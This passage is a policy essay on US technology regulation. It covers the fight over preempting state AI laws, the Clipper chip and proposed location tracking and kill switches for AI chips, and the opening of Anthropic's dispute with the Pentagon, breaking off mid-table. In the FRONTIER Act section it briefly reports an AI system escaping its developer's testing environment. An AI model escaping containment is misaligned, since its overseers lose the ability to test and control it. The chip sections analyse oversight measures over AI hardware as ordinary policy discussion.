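Before Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), online services that moderated users' posts took on more legal risk than those that did not. In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. An earlier court had found that CompuServe, which did not moderate, was not liable. Two members of the House, the Republican Chris Cox and the Democrat Ron Wyden, wrote Section 230 in response. One clause stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, and another protects sites that remove material in good faith. Section 230 overrides conflicting state laws but leaves federal criminal law and copyright in force. Cox (2020) testified about it at a Senate hearing on *The PACT Act and Section 230*. In the hearing's title, senators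 described it as "the law that helped create the internet".

The Clinton White House published its "Framework for Global Electronic Commerce" in July 1997. According to *Restoring US Leadership on Digital Policy* (2023), a report by the technology think tank ITIF, the president's adviser Ira Magaziner drafted it. Magaziner wanted private companies to lead and governments to avoid "undue restrictions on electronic commerce", including licensing and new taxes. Where governments had to act, he wanted simple, predictable rules to protect competition, privacy and intellectual property and to prevent fraud.

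The Framework did not bind the states. Clinton directed the heads of federal agencies to follow its principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997), but only Congress or the courts could have overridden state law. The administration asked states to agree among themselves on "a uniform, simple approach" to taxing online commerce, and it supported model commercial codes that each state would adopt separately. When Magaziner wrote of "preempting these harmful actions before they take root", he mostly meant the actions of foreign governments.

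The Internet Tax Freedom Act did bind the states, but only on taxes. For three years it barred new taxes on internet access, and taxes that singled out online sales or applied twice to the same sale. States could still charge ordinary sales tax on goods bought online. Cox and Wyden, by then a senator, also sponsored this law. Congress kept renewing it and made it permanent in 2016.

### How Thierer made a doctrine of it

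Adam Thierer, the free-market advocate who co-wrote the 2009 definition of cyberlibertarianism, drew a general rule from these measures. In a 2017 essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he paired the Framework with *Reno v. ACLU*, which the Supreme Court decided five days before the Framework's release. He wrote that together they were "a Magna Carta moment" that made permissionless innovation the American approach to digital technology. He gave his reasons more fully in R Street Institute's *The Policy Origins of the Digital Revolution*, which marked 25 years since a speech by Magaziner.

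Magaziner had argued in that speech that technology changes faster than governments can act, so a rule tied to one technology will be out of date before it takes effect. Thierer infers that rules written in advance will miss many of the real problems and block products that nobody has thought of yet. As evidence, he points out that 18 of the 25 largest digital companies are American, while Europe, which he says regulated more heavily, has few notable ones. He concludes that anyone who opposes a new technology should have to show why it must not go ahead.

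That conclusion goes further than the Framework. Magaziner accepted regulation as "a necessary means to achieve an important goal" if there was broad agreement on the goal. This is a demanding test, but a law against AI-assisted bioweapons might pass it. In an article for the R Street Institute, Thierer cited a different precedent for the burden of proof, a communications statute that requires opponents of a new service to show that it is against the public interest. By his own account, the Federal Communications Commission mostly ignores the statute.

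### The ten-year moratorium

Thierer wrote that article in May 2024 to propose a "learning period" for AI. He counted more than 700 federal and state AI bills, and cited Colorado's new law on algorithmic discrimination and an earlier version of SB 1047. He asked Congress to block new AI regulators, licensing schemes and open-ended liability, and to override the more burdensome state laws. Existing laws on civil rights and consumer protection would still apply to AI, and states would keep their authority over areas such as education, insurance and policing. He named the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a possible template, along with a 2004 law that had held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

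A year later, House Republicans put a moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and automated decision systems, as quoted in the Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. It exempted some laws, including general laws that treat AI like other technology. In an interview excerpted in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, Thierer said he had suggested the idea in 2024 and drawn on the 1998 law, but had written none of the bill's language. He had also wanted to restrain federal regulators, which the bill did not do.

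Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, led the Senate effort. Budget rules limit what a budget bill can contain, so he tied the moratorium to funding. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that states would have had to comply to get a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure. Cruz repeatedly cited the 1990s. During the debate he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the choice of light regulation in the United States and heavy regulation in Europe had "benefited America massively". Later that year, in remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he credited Clinton with signing an order that "memorialized a light touch regulatory approach to the internet". Americans for Tax Reform, a campaign group, urged Congress to preempt AI regulation as it had preempted internet taxes.

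This is strong evidence of influence. A man who had defined cyberlibertarianism in 2009 proposed the policy and named the statute he took it from, and legislators took up both the policy and the precedent. The citations are weaker evidence of why each senator wanted the moratorium. A Republican might quote Bill Clinton to win Democratic votes, and Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the measure was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, which had their own reasons for wanting it.

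Cruz tried to save the moratorium through a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would have cut it from ten years to five and exempted some laws protecting children and artists. Public Citizen, a consumer group, replied in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new wording "fixes nothing". Blackburn withdrew from the compromise within a day and co-sponsored the amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July 2025. According to MeriTalk, Cruz voted for it too, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. The margin therefore overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because by then its supporters had nothing to gain from voting to keep a provision that was sure to be removed.

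### Who opposed it, and why

The market strand of cyberlibertarianism mostly supported the moratorium. Americans for Prosperity argued that a patchwork of state laws would "strangle innovation & crush startups", in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*. Small companies often can't afford the lawyers that large ones use to follow fifty sets of rules. This is a reasonable argument for one set of rules, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

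More than 140 organisations, including universities and labour unions, signed a letter against it. According to Tech Policy Press, they feared that AI companies could cause great social harm without facing any consequences. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, drew the opposite lesson from the internet's history, saying social media had shown that it is "close to impossible to play catch up" once harmful business models have taken hold. Blackburn, on the right, similarly said states had to be free to act until Congress passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, because otherwise large companies could go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives".

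Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted states to keep protecting people from present harms. In *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), EPIC thanked the amendment's sponsors for preserving that power. In the 1990s, civil libertarians had often fought state and federal censorship in federal court. But Congress has never passed a general consumer privacy law, so states have passed their own.

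Campaigners on AI safety had a more tactical reason. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group with funding from safety-focused donors, supports state laws because it expects them to pass much faster than federal ones, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Someone who thinks a catastrophe could happen within a few years can't wait ten years for Congress. But that person might well trade state laws for a strong federal one, while someone defending states' power over privacy would give up much more in such a trade. The two groups began to disagree when Congress offered one in 2026.

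### Preemption without Congress

In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump issued Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The plan depended on lawsuits and financial pressure because a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, raised that objection at once, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

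Pressure on states has worked without a court ruling. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement based on notices to consumers. Polis had doubts about the original law when he signed it in 2024, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill on frontier AI. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator.

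The December order also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices could override state AI laws. For example, a state might require a developer to adjust a model that rates loan applicants because its ratings disadvantage one ethnic group. Under the administration's theory, the adjusted ratings may be less accurate, so the state would be forcing the company to deceive its customers, and federal law would override the state's. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement along these lines. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

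The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected on free-speech grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Tori Noble and Hayley Tsukayama wrote that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth", and urged the FTC to return to protecting consumers. Whichever party is in power, an agency that can punish a model's answers as inaccurate can decide which answers count as accurate, even on disputed subjects. The civil-liberties strand was defending speech against a federal agency that was trying to remove state regulation that the market strand also opposed.

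Groups in the market strand had their own complaints about the administration. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance praised most of the plan but regretted its grants and tax incentives for small businesses that adopt AI, because it thought a technology this useful could succeed without federal help.

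### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, the same period as the original ban on internet taxes. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". The Washington Examiner reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed parts of the draft.

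On 23 July the two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. In exchange, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors and set terms for what state agencies buy.

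Much of SB 53 falls within those three areas. A court would have to decide whether "new" covers only later laws or also obligations that California already imposes beyond the federal ones. If it covers only later laws, developers would have to prepare reports for two governments.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes statements of support from six sponsors. Scott Peters repeats the old complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and Trahan promises developers a single national standard, but none of the six mentions the 1990s. Obernolte and Trahan argue from catastrophic risk, and Erin Houchin cites an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. The demand for a single national rule remained, but its sponsors no longer wanted that rule to be permissionless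 innovation.

The trade divided the moratorium's opponents. Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the FRONTIER Act, Capitol Releases reported. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI, called it the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement also carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, however, criticised the preemption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. California's protection for whistleblowers would probably survive because it is outside the three areas, but employees in many other states have nothing similar.

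Senate negotiators were considering much heavier regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. A supporter of permissionless innovation who had campaigned for preemption might get it in a law that also let officials block new models.

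Anthropic had also been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators who test models would need no licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and after criticism Anthropic admitted that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Vague wording is a serious fault in a preemption clause because companies can use it to challenge laws that Congress never meant to remove. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier, so its critics had some reason to ask how much of that law it wanted to keep.

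None of these bills has become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January. Democrats won the House in November and will control its committees from January. On 19 November Trahan published a summary calling for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. That would satisfy many of the bill's critics, but it would deny technology companies most of what they wanted from preemption, since California could keep setting a stricter rule for everyone.

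### The election money

Both sides also raised money for the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, began in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It supports candidates of either party who favour a single national policy and opposes some who have sponsored state AI laws.

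Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, started a rival network, Public First, and aimed to raise $50 million for candidates who want stronger safeguards. Carson also leads ARI. Anthropic gave Public First $20 million in February 2026. Forbes estimated in late 2025 that the wider lobbying fight over state AI laws was worth $150 million.

The accelerationists' side therefore started with far more money, but it has yet to get a preemption law through Congress. The House result is poor evidence about either network's influence, because each supported candidates in both parties and few people choose a representative because of AI policy. The donations also don't show how much the ideas of the 1990s matter, since Andreessen Horowitz has a doctrine that favours preemption and also owns shares in companies that would benefit from it.

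### Did light rules make the internet grow?

The history is more complicated than Cruz and Thierer suggest. The web was already growing very fast, and Amazon and eBay were already in business, when the Framework appeared in July 1997. The Framework can't have caused that growth, though it may have discouraged officials from interfering with it.

Washington also intervened in the technology industry at times. Jakub Kraus, in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), lists the antitrust case against Microsoft, the children's privacy rules that Congress passed in 1998, and a copyright law from the same year that added some restrictions and removed others. These interventions may account for part of what followed. The Microsoft case, for instance, restrained a company that could have used its control of personal computers against newer firms.

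Cruz's main evidence is a comparison with Europe. He says the American and EU economies were almost the same size in 1993 and the American one is now more than 50% larger. He attributes the gap to technology and to shale oil and gas, so even on his account internet policy explains only part of it. The figure also depends on exchange rates, and Britain has since left the EU. Kraus objects that most major European technology rules came when American companies already dominated the market. A 2002 privacy directive may have reduced investment in online advertising, but it came too late to explain why Google started in California.

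Kraus thinks Cruz has a stronger case about fragmentation. A European start-up that wants to expand faces many languages and up to 27 national sets of rules. This supports a single set of rules for the United States, though it doesn't show that the rules should be light. Thierer came closer to making this distinction after the moratorium failed. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he proposed that federal officials oversee the safety of frontier models, arguing that states lack the expertise and classified intelligence to do it. Under his proposal, states would continue to punish harmful uses under general laws. He still wanted the federal rules to be light, but accepted that they might include new transparency requirements.

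Section 230 is the policy most likely to have had an effect, because no company could check millions of posts a day for defamation, and sites that depend on their users' writing would have been much riskier to run without it. Stanger (2024) told a House committee that the law succeeded in unleashing innovation, but quoted her co-author Jaron Lanier's warning that it was a gift to "the network effect winners", the companies whose services become more useful as more people join. Light rules helped new firms start and then helped a few of them become very powerful. AI developers probably can't rely on the same protection, because Section 230 covers what other people post and a chatbot writes its own answers. Cox and Wyden have both said it doesn't cover generative AI.

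The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a weak precedent for the moratorium. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that the act dealt with one well-defined activity, whereas the moratorium would have covered nearly every law aimed at AI, including those on hiring software and deepfakes. A mistaken tax rule also does limited damage, since a state can collect the money later. The 1998 pause was supposed to last three years but never ended, which is a reason to doubt that a learning period for AI would be temporary.

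Magaziner's argument about speed also poses a problem for the moratorium. If AI changes too much every few months for anyone to write sensible rules, it is also too unpredictable for anyone to know that a ten-year ban on state rules will still make sense in its third year. Thierer replies that waiting lets officials learn which problems are real. They could learn a good deal about hiring software this way, because the people it rejects can complain, but they would learn much less about a model's ability to help make a pathogen. The developer runs most of those tests and can keep the results private unless a law requires disclosure.

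## The Clipper chip and proposals to track AI chips

The Clinton White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993, four years before it promised to leave internet commerce largely to private companies. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls against ordinary eavesdroppers, but the government could obtain the keys so that police with a court order could listen in. Civil libertarians, cypherpunks and technology companies fought the chip, and by 1996 it had failed. In August 2025, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, cited Clipper in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* as a reason to reject built-in controls on its own products.

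### How key escrow worked, and why Clipper failed

In key escrow, someone other than the user holds a copy of the key that unlocks the user's messages. Each Clipper chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key. The government split a copy of that key into two parts, each useless alone, and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office of the Treasury.

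When two people spoke, their phones agreed on a new key for that conversation. Each chip encrypted a copy of the conversation key with its own permanent key and sent the encrypted copy over the line with its serial number. Police who had tapped the call could read the serial number with special equipment, then take a court order to the two agencies to get both parts of the permanent key. They could then rebuild the permanent key, decrypt the conversation key and listen. The permanent key never changed, so it would also open every other call that police had recorded from the same phone. Users had to trust officials to delete it afterwards.

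The EFF and the ACLU objected that the government was asking citizens to hand over their keys before anyone suspected them of a crime. Barlow attacked the plan in *Wired*. Companies expected foreign customers to refuse a phone that American officials could unlock, and export rules already stopped them from selling strong encryption abroad. The government asked for public comments on the standard, and two of the 320 it received were favourable.

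In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a flaw in the Clipper chip's design. The receiving chip was supposed to reject a call unless an encrypted copy of the key came with it, but the check was so short that a user could generate fakes until one passed. That user would then have the NSA's encryption without the government's access. The method was too slow for most telephone calls, so the flaw embarrassed the government but was of limited practical use. Low demand hurt the scheme more. It was voluntary, people who cared about privacy could get PGP free of charge, and criminals had no reason to buy a phone whose calls police could decrypt. Foreign firms could also sell encryption whose keys no American agency held.

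Opponents concluded that building in access for the government weakens security for everyone, because thieves and foreign spies may be able to use it too. Clipper is weak evidence for this. Hardly anyone used it, so nobody had much reason to steal the escrowed keys, and the flaw Blaze found let users keep the government out. Later cases are stronger evidence. In 2004 and 2005, intruders in Vodafone's Greek network listened to about 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's, by using wiretapping functions that the manufacturer had built into the network's switches for police.

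### Why some safety researchers want rules for chips

AI training requires a great deal of physical hardware, whereas Barlow wrote that there was no matter in cyberspace. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A developer would need to run roughly 32,000 of them for three months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both SB 1047 and SB 53. A cluster of that size fills a large building and draws tens of megawatts.

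Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the general case for governing AI through chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Officials can detect large clusters, count the chips in them and deny chips to particular buyers, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. None of this is true of model weights, which anyone can copy. Safety researchers who favour this approach, which they call compute governance, hope that chips could one day let rival countries check that neither is secretly training a model they had agreed not to build. The same paper warned that such controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

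Controls on chips work better for enforcing rules on training AI models than rules on using them, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given ability.

American legislators want to track chips mainly to keep them out of China. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips into the country in three months of 2025. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smuggling happens.

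### What a signal's delay can prove

The most discussed way to check a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second, so if the round trip takes *t* seconds, the chip must be within 300,000 × *t* / 2 kilometres of the server.

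Suppose an exporter has a licence to ship a chip to Singapore, and a landmark server there receives the chip's reply 4 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip is at most 600 km away, because no signal travels faster than light. In practice it is closer, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply, however good its connection.

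A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is. A chip that replies after 40 milliseconds could be up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes most of China, but a congested network could delay a reply from Singapore by as much. A smuggler can add delay to make a chip seem farther away, but he can't make it seem nearer unless he extracts its secret key and leaves a cheap machine in Singapore to answer for it. Locations near a border are also hard to verify. A landmark in Hanoi, less than 200 km from China, would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule China out.

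Estimating a chip's location from network delay requires no satellite receiver. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mentions a demonstration on H100 chips. The Decoder reported that Nvidia's tool also uses this method.

A location check does not stop a chip from working. To stop one, officials would need a remote shutdown feature, or "kill switch", which disables the chip on command or when it fails to receive permission to continue. Buterin's proposed pause button is one such feature.

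A location check also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, and the check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" around the export rules. To close that path, cloud companies have to check their customers' identities, as banks do. The Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

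Of the three measures, identity checks reveal the most about people. A customer who must show a passport to rent a computer gives up some of the privacy that the cypherpunks wanted to protect. The EFF's complaint about SB 1047's rules for cloud companies followed that tradition. But a rule that applies only to customers renting thousands of chips would leave nearly everyone else anonymous, which a universal Clipper would not have done.

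### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, reproduced by congress.wiki, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026. Huizenga's office reported a vote of 42 to 0 in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. The Bloomberg Government article linked the new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, in which prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

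The bill had become much more flexible by June, when Huizenga (2026) offered it as an addition to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Commerce would have a year to require some "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. This could be a check by signal delay, but it could also be periodic visits by auditors or signed statements from a trusted American company that its chips were all accounted for. Chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for data centres would be exempt. The Act might therefore lead to very little electronic tracking, despite its reputation as a tracking law.

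For a civil libertarian, two other clauses matter more. One lets Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Under the other, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area) or changes to hardware. But the clause does not forbid Commerce to require them, and after two years, having studied ways to prevent unauthorised use, the department could order "enhanced" mechanisms. Under Huizenga's text, officials must give priority to confidentiality and cybersecurity when they do so, which would help a chipmaker argue against a kill switch but might not be enough to prevent one.

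Others think the Act requires too little. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections. A smuggler with notice can borrow or move chips before the auditors arrive. She also notes that some of the deadlines are longer than her own estimate of how soon advanced AI will come.

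The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reported. That month Senate negotiators planned to put the Chip Security Act into their version, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on Senator Jim Banks' website.

The campaign gained force in November, when Huang stepped down over reports of a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson on a "developing consensus" for limits. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November.

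On 5 December Banks said that export-control measures by Cotton and other senators were "baked into" the Senate's defence bill, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He did not mention the Chip Security Act by name. The Act is close to becoming law, but the Senate has yet to pass its bill and both chambers must then agree on a single text, so Congress could still change or remove it.

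### Nvidia's argument from Clipper

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote the August 2025 statement for both American politicians, who were discussing built-in controls, and China's internet regulator, which had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor says Nvidia*. Reber denied that the chips had backdoors. He argued that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and listed some of the equipment that relies on Nvidia's processors, from CT scanners to air-traffic radar. He wrote that Clipper had created central weaknesses for adversaries to exploit and that its backdoor had undermined users' confidence.

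The Clipper precedent was obviously useful to Nvidia because it is the example security engineers know best. Nothing in the statement suggests that the company got its view from Clipper.

The comparison with Clipper fits a kill switch fairly well. Someone who stole the means to disable chips remotely could shut down many data centres at once, and a government could use the same power against owners it disliked. The harm would be sabotage rather than the eavesdropping that Clipper risked, but in both cases a few secrets control many devices. Clipper's designers split each key between two agencies of one government. Buterin's pause button relies on signatures from three international bodies, which would be more independent of each other. A thief who stole one signing key could not switch anything off, but an attack that disabled any one of the bodies could still shut down the chips.

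It fits location checks much less well. Clipper would have exposed private conversations, whereas an intruder who broke into a location system would learn where the chips are, and perhaps how many a company owns, but not what anyone was computing. A list of the world's largest clusters is still worth protecting, because it would interest competitors, thieves and military planners, but its exposure would be a smaller loss than that of people's telephone calls. The chips concerned are also in data centres, and few private individuals own any.

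Critics of the Chip Security Act often quote Reber's statement, but it did not directly address location checks. The bill required location verification and did not mandate kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) pointed out at the time. Others objected to location verification directly. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the feature itself could compromise the systems that the chips power.

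Any software added to a chip can contain mistakes, but the risk depends on how much the software is allowed to do. A chip that only signs a random number needs no access to its owner's data. Software experts consulted by Reuters thought engineers could verify location without compromising a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

Blaze's discovery is more relevant to location checks than the lesson people usually take from Clipper. He showed that users could defeat the government's access, and smugglers have the same motive and more money. They also have the chip in their own building for years, which gives them time to attack its stored key. A tracking system is most likely to fail by reporting that chips are in Singapore when they are in Shenzhen.

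Foreign buyers shunned Clipper, and some might now prefer Chinese chips to American ones that Washington can track. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and its rivals, warned that hasty mandates could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies", in a statement quoted by *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But foreign buyers have fewer alternatives than they did in 1993, because very few companies can make a competitive AI chip, whereas anyone could write encryption software.

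### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia sells chips to China when the US government allows it. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow exports of its H200 there in return for 25% of the sales, American Bazaar reported. Chinese customers who feared an American off switch would be less likely to buy. Nvidia also earns money from chips that middlemen later smuggle, whether or not it knows of the plan. Independent security researchers have made the same argument about kill switches as Reber for decades, and Nvidia's financial interest doesn't make it wrong. But that interest is a reason to be careful with the industry's claims about what is feasible, which outsiders find harder to check.

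Those claims have not held up well. When the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026, Nvidia had already announced Fleet Intelligence, software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, later said Nvidia's staff had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

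Nvidia at first described location checks as opt-in, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. This fit the distinction Reber drew in 2025, when he wrote that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". But around 1 December 2026, as Huang prepared to testify, the company said it would require "neocloud" providers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that the Commerce Department can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The feature is still software that customers know about, but these providers can no longer refuse it, and the requirement makes it hard for the industry to keep calling location checks infeasible.

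The bill's supporters also have commercial interests. GeoComply, which sells location verification, urged Congress to pass the bill in a paper it co-wrote with ASF, *The Chip Security Act* (2026).

### Designs that reveal less

Researchers have tried to design controls that give regulators the information they need and disclose little else. In the simplest design, a landmark would report only that a chip is within several hundred kilometres. An independent body could hold the records and tell the government only about chips that fail the check. The Chip Security Act would allow this kind of reporting, but it would also allow a full register of locations and users, and a government with both options may well choose the register.

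Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to verify what chips are used for in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, a short code computed from its weights. If an inspector later asked, the developer could show that a permitted training run had produced those fingerprints without giving up its data or weights. Inspectors would have to visit only a sample of chips, but someone would need to keep track of where chips go so that nobody could assemble a large cluster of unregistered ones.

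Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) that chips can be controlled without secret monitoring or backdoors. They suggested "operating licences", which a chip would need to renew to keep running at full capacity. Such a licence could reveal almost nothing about the owner's work, which addresses the objection about privacy, but the objection about power remains because whoever issues the licences can decline to renew them.

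That problem is hard to avoid because, without a shutdown feature, officials can't do much about a chip that stops responding to location checks. They learn that it may have gone missing, but they can't get it back. They can refuse to let the same buyer have more chips, which would deter a large cloud company but matter much less to a shell company set up for one shipment. Each chip that disappears will strengthen the case for letting officials switch chips off.

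## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Safety researchers and cyberlibertarians disagreed over SB 1047 and still disagree over tracking chips, but in 2026 many of them supported the same side in a lawsuit. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision, or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk".

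### From contract terms to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the terms on which the department used Claude had always contained the two restrictions. The department still gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

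Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not yet reliable enough. That objection may lapse as models improve. The company also objected to mass surveillance, partly because AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and better models would make that problem worse.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products,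 and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under a 2011 law on sensitive national-security computer systems and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, and the courts disagreed.

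| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
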